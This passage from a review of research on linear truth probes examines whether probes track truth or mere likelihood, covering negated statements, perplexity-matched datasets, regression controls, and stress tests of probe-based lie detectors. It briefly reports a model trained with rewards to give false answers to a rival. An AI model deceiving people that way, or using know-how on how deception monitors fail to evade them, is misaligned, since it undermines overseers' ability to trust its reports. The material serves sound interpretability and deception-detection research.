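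Marks and Tegmark give an explanation of this kind, in which the rival property is the close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". Likelihood would also fit as the rival property. As the explanation predicts, probes generalised better when trained on both plain and negated city statements, with most of the improvement on negated translations. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") also labelled over 95% of the plain translation statements correctly. That result is less informative than it looks, because likelihood alone would do about as well on those statements.

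In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler describe the same geometry in several models. True and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. One direction tracks truth in all statements, and the other changes sign when a statement contains a negation.

How well probes handle negation also depends on the model's size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the models rather than from the probing method.

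Their evidence supports this only in part. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-2-13B this was layer 13, which lies between the layers where Marks and Tegmark found the two directions at right angles and the layers where they found them aligned. A slightly later layer might have given a better result.

A probe that scores well above chance on negated statements cannot be relying on likelihood alone. A score below chance is harder to interpret, because the probe could be tracking either likelihood or association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated as well as likely to appear together, and inserting "not" into a statement that pairs them reverses how both properties relate to truth.

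### Text that is likely or unlikely but not true or false

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood and tested whether those probes could detect truth. They had LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of the LLaMA-2 models, write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. They ended each passage with either the token the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. One likely passage is a blurb for a market report on knitted sweaters that breaks off after "outlook for". One unlikely passage is a programming question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". The passages are not factual statements, so a probe trained to separate the two groups has no truth labels to learn from.

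These probes were accurate on the plain translation statements, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where likelihood and truth were negatively correlated. The direction that separates likely endings from unlikely ones is therefore not a general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

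The dataset covers only a narrow kind of likelihood, because the two groups differ only in the last token. A false statement can be improbable because of several words or the combination of its parts. The 100th-ranked token often breaks the grammar, as in the "python" example, so the probe may have learned to detect ungrammatical sentences. That token also comes at the end of the passage, whereas in the template statements the word that makes them true or false comes before the full stop at which Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state. A likelihood probe trained on whole sentences might have performed better on the factual datasets.

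### A likelihood direction that changes the model's answers

In another experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label. They added a probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement and measured how the model's answer changed. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false example in the probe's training data into the average true one. For the likelihood probes, adding it would turn an unlikely ending into a likely one.

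Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The size of the effect is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.5 for false statements and +0.5 for true ones, and the intervention raises D for false statements to +0.2. The effect is then 0.7/1.0 = 0.7. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements likewise measures the change from true to false.

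| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated (difference in means) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain only (difference in means) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Number comparisons, both forms (difference in means) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings (difference in means) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
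| Likely and unlikely endings (logistic regression) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction for likely endings had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, not far below the 0.85 of the best truth direction. It was much more effective than the direction from number comparisons, even though the latter came from labelled true and false statements. The likely-endings direction was less effective at making the model treat true statements as false, with 0.54 against 0.97.

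Marks and Tegmark suggest that the result may come from the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood in the translation statements. If the model's answers on this dataset depend partly on likelihood, making a false statement look likely would push the answer towards TRUE. But the correlation doesn't explain why logistic regression, trained on the same passages, found a direction with almost no effect in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unanswered questions. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would show whether the effect depends on a positive correlation between truth and likelihood.

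Intervening on a direction can change a model's true/false answers even if the direction does not separate true statements from false ones in general. An intervention on data where truth and likelihood agree therefore cannot show that a probe detects truth.

### Context that makes the false answer probable

A newer test makes false answers more likely than true ones without using negation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give the model a game of yes/no questions about whether numbers are prime, even or odd. Each question comes with the correct answer, under the heading "Factual assessment". The game awards a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. In their example, the assistant answers two of the first four questions correctly, then gives wrong answers from round 5 to round 16. In round 17, the question is whether 11 is prime.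 The researchers insert "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and compare the probe's scores.

With this context, the false answer was more probable than the true one in all 100 pairs, as intended. The average log-likelihood was −0.001 for false answers, which is near certainty, and −4.383 for true ones. The reversal is therefore more complete than in either of Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets.

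The design has two weaknesses. Since the prompt contains the correct answer, a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches it, without using anything the model learned in training. The scoring rule also rewards the wrong answer, so a probe that fails may be tracking which answer the context calls for rather than likelihood itself.

Von Klinski and colleagues applied the test to eight published probes. One, which they call Marks/Bürger Truth, was trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain and negated statements, which Bürger and colleagues also used. They also tested a version of this probe adapted to chat, Marks/Bürger Lie. The other seven published probes came from Zou and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Cundy and Gleave. All the probes are linear but differ in training data, and some also differ in the token they read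 and the method used to find the direction. The table gives their AUROCs on the likelihood test.

| Probe | Contrast in the training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | Honest and deceptive answers, each followed by this question | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
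| Cundy and Gleave | Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| Zou | True statements after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Nearly the same as Zou | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |
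| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.476 |
| New probe | Statements as in Marks/Bürger Lie, plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

### Why some probes pass

The Marks/Bürger probes were trained on data in which likelihood did not reliably indicate truth. The true version of a plain statement is usually more probable than the false one, but the reverse holds for negated statements. A probe that relied on likelihood would therefore misclassify many training examples. This is probably why both versions of the probes did so well on Llama, even though the test has a different format from the training data and contains no negations.

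The two instruction-based probes have the opposite problem. Their training statements are all true, and the label depends on whether the preceding instruction is to be honest or dishonest. A true statement should be less probable after an instruction to be untruthful, and it also violates that instruction. The "honest" examples are therefore more probable and consistent with their instructions, and nothing in the data separates these properties from truth. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored at or below chance on all three models, as one would expect from such training data.

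Cundy and Gleave's dataset is the largest, with 129,776 replies, and pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. But a reply that repeats information from the prompt is usually more probable than one that contradicts it, so truth is still confounded with likelihood despite the dataset's size. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe comes from a single pair of answers, so its direction reflects any property that differs between "yes" and "no" in that context, including likelihood.

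The "Did you lie?" probe passed on all three models. The model generates both the honest answers and the lies used to train the probe, each after an instruction that makes them likely, so the two groups should differ less in likelihood. The probe also reads the answer to the follow-up question instead of the original reply. Either feature could explain the probe's success, and von Klinski and colleagues did not test them separately.

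A probe's score depends on the format, the token and the model as well as the training data. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored 0.64 on Llama and 1.00 on Gemma 4. The two Marks/Bürger probes were trained on the same statements, but on Gemma 4 the chat version scored 0.999 and the other 0.592, while on Gemma 3 the chat version scored lower. A probe that passes on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

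### Training on reversed examples

For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues kept the plain and negated statements and added a third kind of example. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer every question with "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" in one copy, labelled honest, and "No" in another, labelled deceptive. In such examples, each of the three models gave the false answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. These forced-opposite examples are therefore a reversed dataset, used here to train the probe.

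The likelihood test is one of three that von Klinski and colleagues built. The other two set truth against the stated belief of a character the model plays and against compliance with a formatting instruction. On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one of the three tests. The new probe scored at least 0.988 on every test in all three models. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed the new probe's training data around these confounds.

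They also changed one component at a time on Llama. Reading the token that ends the assistant's turn, instead of the statement's last token, lowered the likelihood score slightly, from 0.982 to 0.923. Putting the statements into chat format raised it to 1.000. The forced-opposite examples could not improve on that, but they raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Negated statements thus seem to be enough to separate truth from likelihood in this model, and the forced-opposite examples mainly remove the dependence on compliance.

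In a more demanding check, von Klinski and colleagues used answers that the models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first placed each false answer after the character's prompt and each true answer after an ordinary assistant prompt. The true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs, so likelihood again helped to identify it. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the true answer should be less probable. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while the new probe's hardly changed (0.980 and 0.976).

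On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests, including the likelihood test, with scores of at least 0.99, but it scored 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds still to be found.

### What a score below chance leaves open

A probe can fail a reversed test even when the hidden states contain the truth. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which Gemma-2-9B had to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. After training with rewards, the model gave the rival a false answer in every test. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

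The second probe had about twice as many training examples and also had labelled data from the rival, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the required answer. The prompt also stated the secret bit, and the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. The same caution applies to von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood test. In a variant where Llama-3.1-8B had to infer the bit, two evaluations of probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached only 0.87 and 0.96.

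Training a probe on one kind of reversal also does not guarantee that it will withstand another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%, and a probe trained without this prompt ranked false answers above true ones. When the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, the resulting direction remained largely stable on general questions, even during long conversations on other subjects.

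The new direction still reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. In one case, Lampinen and colleagues replayed a dialogue in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Before the dialogue, the model answered 78% of the questions about its subject correctly, and afterwards it answered none correctly. The conversation had in effect created a dataset in which false answers were more probable than true ones, and the probe's ranking flipped too. This happened even though the researchers had used these conversations to help choose the probe's layer.

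False text in the prompt does not always have this effect. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions after two correct and three incorrect examples, and their probes performed almost as well as after five correct ones. They did not instruct the model to answer wrongly, and three incorrect examples may not have been enough to make the wrong answer more probable than the right one. Lampinen and colleagues found much smaller changes after science-fiction stories than after conversations in which the assistant had made the false claims itself.

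## Holding likelihood constant

Reversed datasets make true statements less likely than false ones, but they rely on negation or unusual prompts, which also change other things about the text. Researchers can instead hold likelihood fixed in two ways. They can build a matched dataset, in which the model assigns equal probability to true and false statements. Or they can keep an ordinary dataset, measure the log probability of each statement, and calculate how much a probe adds to log probability as a predictor of truth.

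### Minimal pairs

The usual starting point is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one content word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's hidden state from the other's cancels the topic and the shared wording but not likelihood, because the word that makes the sentence false usually also makes it less probable.

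Azaria and Mitchell built most of their false statements similarly, but drew the replacement at random. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) object in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that this produces sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Language models are unlikely to generate such a sentence, so rejecting it does not show that a probe could catch the errors models actually make.

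Before changing the data, Servedio and colleagues repeated the original experiment, training 20 probes for each of five layers in both models. The best average accuracies were 0.828 for Llama 2 7B (at layer 16) and 0.711 for OPT-6.7b, both within 0.002 of the original figures. The original result therefore replicates, but this doesn't show how much of it depends on the random replacements.

### Choosing false statements by perplexity

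Servedio and colleagues' procedure uses the language model under study to pick the false statements, so each model gets its own dataset:

1. Take a true statement, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", and make a candidate sentence from every other symbol in the dataset.
2. Compute the model's perplexity for each candidate and rank them all, including the true one.
3. Keep the fact only if the true sentence ranks among the lowest share α of the candidates. They set α to 0.1, and treat a low rank as a sign that the model knows the fact.
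4. Discard every false sentence unless its perplexity is below (1 + β) times that of the true one, with β also set to 0.1.
5. Draw one of the remaining false sentences at random, with a preference for low perplexity.

For tantalum, the original dataset used Cs, the symbol for caesium, as the false symbol. With Llama 2 7B, the new procedure chose Tm, the symbol for thulium. The perplexities below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the true sentence has a perplexity of 20, the third lowest. That sentence passes step 3, and the limit in step 4 is 1.1 × 20 = 22.

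| Symbol in the sentence | Perplexity | Below 22? | Probability compared with the true sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tm | 16 | Yes | 6 times higher |
| Ti | 18 | Yes | 2.3 times higher |
| Ta (true) | 20 | | |
| Te | 21 | Yes | 1.5 times lower |
| Cs | 60 | No | about 6,600 times lower |

The last column assumes that every sentence has eight tokens. A sentence of n tokens with perplexity PP has probability PP⁻ⁿ, so the false sentence is (PP_true / PP_false)ⁿ times as probable as the true one. For Tm this ratio is (20/16)⁸, or about 6.

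The rule removes sentences like the one with Cs, which a likelihood probe would reject easily. But it sets only an upper limit on perplexity, so a false sentence with a perplexity of 10 would also pass, although it is 256 times more probable than the true one. Even within the 10% margin, differences in probability grow with sentence length. At the limit, a false sentence of eight tokens is about half as probable as the true one, and a false sentence of 20 tokens is about a seventh as probable. Adding a lower limit of (1 − β) would narrow these differences. Classifying the finished dataset by perplexity alone would test for any that remain, and should give an AUROC near 0.5 if the control works.

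### How the probes did on the new statements

The table gives accuracies at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. As in the original study, each probe was tested on a topic left out of its training data.

| Topic | Original statements | New statements, probe trained on original ones | New statements, probe trained on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
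| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In the new data, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that tracked only perplexity should do no better than chance. The averages of 0.74 and 0.77 are therefore evidence that the probes use something other than perplexity. Servedio and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that a probe trained on the old statements does nearly as well on the new statements as one trained on the new statements.

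The drop from 0.83 suggests that absurd falsehoods had made the original test easier. It doesn't show that likelihood was the reason, since fillers that are more probable under the model also tend to be more plausible and more closely associated with the subject. Some topics also became very small. The animal topic fell from 1,008 statements to 116, too few to distinguish an accuracy of 0.58 from guessing with any confidence. Servedio and colleagues also dropped the easy city statements that only say whether a name belongs to a city or a country.

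The third step is limited too, because it keeps only facts that the model already predicts well, so the results provide little evidence about obscure ones. It also assumes that low perplexity indicates knowledge. Servedio and colleagues themselves question this assumption, because models often give similar perplexities to sentences they have and have not seen in training.

### When the model writes both statements

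Templates limit what a false statement can look like. Servedio and colleagues also noticed that the models gave some fillers a low perplexity whatever the subject, so the same wrong answers recurred. For a second dataset, they had the models generate the statements. Each model answered trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers against the reference. The researchers kept only questions where about half the answers were right. For one such question, Llama 2 7B produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

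This selection also roughly balances likelihood, though that was not its stated purpose. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its correct answers have about the same total probability as its wrong ones. Individual answers can still differ in likelihood, since one group may be a single likely answer and the other many unlikely ones.

Probes trained and tested on these statements did little better than chance. The best average accuracy across layers was 0.594 for Llama 2 7B and 0.583 for OPT-6.7b, and choosing a better threshold did not help much. Servedio and colleagues take this as partly contradicting Azaria and Mitchell.

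Another explanation is that a model that gives a wrong answer half the time may have no settled information about the fact, leaving nothing for a probe to find. Holding likelihood constant by selecting questions that the model answers inconsistently also selects questions on which its information is weakest. The template dataset partly avoids this problem because its third step requires the true statement to rank near the top.

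### Measuring what a probe adds

The statistical approach needs no new statements. Its simplest version is stratification, which means sorting the statements into groups with similar log probabilities and computing the probe's AUROC within each group. In the ordinary set of 100 statements described earlier, the likely group has 45 true statements and five false ones, and the unlikely group has five true and 45 false. A probe that detects only whether a statement is likely gives every statement in a group the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both groups, compared with 1 for a probe that detects truth.

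But each of these results depends on only five statements of the rarer kind, and stratification doesn't add any. Real log probabilities also vary continuously, so statements in the same group still differ somewhat in likelihood. Narrower groups reduce this difference but contain fewer statements.

Regression uses all the statements at once. The researcher fits a model such as

log odds of truth = a + b × log probability + c × probe score

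and checks whether including the probe score improves predictions on held-out statements. If the AUROC with both predictors is no higher than with log probability alone, the probe adds nothing detectable by this method. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies the test to two measures of a model's uncertainty about its answers. Their average correlation was 0.67, and adding the second to the first raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average, so the second was largely redundant.

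The result can mislead in both directions. Likelihood already predicts truth well for well-known facts, so even a probe that detects truth can add little. A probe may also improve the prediction while tracking a form of likelihood. For example, a probe might pick up only how strongly the model expected the key word. Unusual phrasing elsewhere would lower the log probability of the whole sentence but leave the probe unaffected, so the probe could predict truth better than that log probability without detecting truth.

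Work on grammar suggests a stricter pair of tests that could be adapted to truth probes. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On tests written by people, the probes were generally better than log probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They were worse than log probability at separating pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility. A probe that tracked only likelihood should have done worse on both tests if it was noisier than log probability, or better on both if it was cleaner.

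### A property that survives the control

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that even after likelihood is ruled out, truth is not the only possible explanation for a probe's results. Lu had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about maths and film actors. For each question, Lu picked one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The interesting cases are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted, because there the truth differs from the model's judgement.

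Lu computed two directions from the hidden states at the end of the original answers, before the follow-up question: a correctness direction, which separates correct from incorrect answers with the model's verdict held fixed, and a verdict direction, which separates accepted from rejected answers with correctness held fixed. Lu then tested the directions from one subject on the conflicting cases from the other. The verdict direction ranked accepted answers above rejected ones, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, with AUROCs for correctness from 0.17 to 0.44.

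To check whether likelihood explained this, Lu predicted each score from the answer's average log probability and length, and kept only the part that these did not predict. The verdict direction still had the higher AUROC in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 0.18 to 0.75. This linear adjustment may miss more complicated effects, but likelihood doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

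An ordinary truth probe, trained by difference in means on correctness labels alone, ranked accepted wrong answers above rejected correct ones in all eight combinations. Lu kept only questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer, and only confident verdicts, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

### Where probes and output probabilities disagree

Researchers more often test whether a probe predicts correctness better than the model's own output probabilities do. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind on GPT2-XL and GPT-J in *Cognitive Dissonance*. On BoolQ (yes/no questions) and CREAK (factual claims), they compared the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". On SciQ (science exam questions), they compared its probabilities for the correct answer and a wrong one.

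Linear probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the margin ranged from 0.7 percentage points for GPT-J on BoolQ to 20.6 points on CREAK. SciQ provides the closest comparison with likelihood, because the output score there is the probability of the answer itself. On that dataset, GPT-J's output probabilities were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate.

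Some researchers had read such gaps between a probe and a model's output as a sign that the model "knows" a statement is false and asserts it anyway. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods' confidence when they disagreed. The probe was rarely confidently right when the output was confidently wrong, except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe had low confidence, or each method did better on a different set of questions. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, while the output probabilities were often overconfident.

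The probes also had an advantage because, unlike the language models, they were trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but lost by 1.7% on BoolQ.

They also averaged the two methods' probabilities, with weights chosen on separate data. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose to 90.5%, so on that dataset the probe and the output probabilities each contained information the other lacked.

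### Confidence beats probes on trivia questions

By 2026, the comparison no longer reliably favoured probes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 500 TriviaQA questions and tried to predict which answers were right. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's answer, adjusted for length. The probes read the hidden state just before the answer or at one of its first four tokens, and the table gives the AUROC at the best position.

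| Model | Parameters | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outperformed the probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. The abstract gives it as 0.157, which does not match these scores. The probes' remaining advantage is that they can flag a question before the model has written anything.

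The comparison put the probe at a slight disadvantage. Confidence is calculated from the whole answer, while the probe uses at most the first few tokens, and 500 questions are not many for training a probe. Roy and colleagues suggest combining the two measures but did not try it, so their result doesn't show whether the probes add anything to confidence.

Other set-ups give the opposite result. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), measures based on output probabilities did no better than chance on TriviaQA and another benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.50, while earlier methods that read hidden states mostly reached 0.80 to 0.94. Since confidence works well in another study of trivia questions, its performance must depend heavily on how the researchers produced and scored the answers.

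### Comparing answers to the same question

The results may disagree partly because the methods were given different sets of answers to rank. Roy and colleagues compared answers to different questions, where a detector can do well by recognising which questions are hard. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that more probable answers are often more likely to be correct across the questions in a dataset, but that this does not hold consistently among answers to the same question. Probes should therefore have more room to improve on likelihood when they rank answers to the same question.

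In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and calculated the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which a method scored the correct answer higher. They tested three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

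One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave probabilities of 0.761 to "BMW", 0.012 to "Volvo" and close to zero to "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted version two, the "True" score five and the probe all eight.

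The probe beat every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average relative improvement of 40% over the best score. The improvement ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe that measured likelihood would be unlikely to do this, because an answer that never appears in so many samples almost certainly has a very low probability.

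Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that the hidden states were likely to contain the relevant fact. Servedio and colleagues did the reverse in their second dataset, which may help explain why their probes did so much worse. The practical gain from Gekhman's probe was still small, since choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples was right 23.7% of the time, against 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer.

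### Good ranking, wrong threshold

Asking the model for a verdict was the best output-based method in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examine how much of a probe's advantage remains when it is compared with such a verdict. They gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, which tests logical validity rather than factual truth. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning.

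Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964, but most of the information it found was also in the model's output scores. The "YES" score was always higher than the "NO" score, and the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Ranking conclusions by this difference gave an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

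The probe's advantage over this difference was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy comparisons like those of Liu and colleagues can therefore exaggerate how much a probe finds beyond the outputs, because a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy without affecting the ranking. GPT-J's output accuracy of 50.4% on CREAK might be an example, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the results there.

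Villuri and colleagues also removed the premises, so the prompt gave no basis for judging whether the conclusion followed. A probe on the smallest model still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Much of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the score fell to 0.592 without the premises but was still 0.915 with them.

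## Plausible events and actual facts

Two sentences can be equally likely as text but describe events that differ in plausibility. Likelihood depends on a sentence's wording, plausibility on how well the event fits what people expect, and truth on whether the event happened. Each row of the table describes one event in two ways, and the second wording should be less likely as text.

| Event | Common wording | Unusual wording |
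|---|---|---|
| Plausible and true | Albert Einstein played the violin. | Fiddling numbered among Einstein's pastimes. |
| Plausible and false | Albert Einstein died in Berlin. | Einstein breathed his last amid Berliners. |
| Implausible and true | A bear served in the Polish army. | The Polish soldiery had a bear in its ranks. |
| Implausible and false | The cow jumped over the moon. | A leaping heifer cleared the moon. |

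Einstein died in Princeton, though it would not have been surprising if he had died in Berlin. A bear named Wojtek was enlisted during the Second World War, unlikely as that sounds. The sentence "The cow jumped over the moon" is familiar from a nursery rhyme, but it describes something impossible.

Definitions of plausibility vary. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, but also counts every attested event as plausible. If "plausible" means only "could happen", every true claim is plausible. Separating plausibility from truth requires the graded sense, in which the bear's enlistment is implausible because few people would expect it.

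### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Early experiments examined whether models give plausible sentences higher probabilities than implausible ones. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency cannot explain a preference. The models scored the possible event higher in 93% to 98% of these pairs, and its average human rating was higher in all of them.

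The models did worse when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They scored the likelier event higher in 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for human ratings. Only two of the five models gave "The principal scolded the child" a higher score than "The child scolded the principal".

Comparisons within a pair also hide how much the scores depend on wording. Across pairs, the models' scores for the plausible and implausible versions had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence that scored high usually still scored high when the roles were swapped. When words were replaced with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings of the original and reworded sentences had a correlation of 0.90, but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. Kauf and colleagues concluded that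 a sentence's raw probability cannot be used directly as a measure of plausibility.

Language models can even assign a higher probability to an impossible event than to a possible one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" with the same sentence ending in "brake". Only the explorer could issue a ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. Larger models were no better, and Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters never scored above chance at any stage of training.

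### Vectors for kinds of events

A model's hidden states may separate possible from impossible events even when its output probabilities do not. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences describing four categories of events. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, and using fire is impossible. Chilling it using yesterday is inconceivable, because the Idea makes no sense in any possible world. The sentences came from a 2025 study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, who estimated that the four kinds appear about equally often in natural text.

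For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues built what they call a modal difference vector. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in category, read the hidden state at each full stop, and averaged the differences within pairs. This is the difference-in-means method used for truth probes, with different labels. To classify a new pair, such as one sentence describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, they scored both sentences along the vector and labelled the one with the higher score as probable.

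They tested the vectors on three other datasets, which contained different violations, such as someone about to be born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability for every combination of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. The vectors also reliably separated pairs like the one with the brake, where sentence probability was systematically wrong. Results for smaller models were mixed, with sentence probability better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

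The vectors also affected what the models wrote. Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" and "bottle of milk", among others. After an intervention with the vector for impossible events, the continuations included "new song" and "snake". The effect was imprecise, since the same intervention also produced a sentence about someone measuring furniture with a laser, which is possible.

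### The order in which the distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues found that distinctions between kinds of events emerged in the same order across training checkpoints, layers and model sizes. Inconceivable events separated from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

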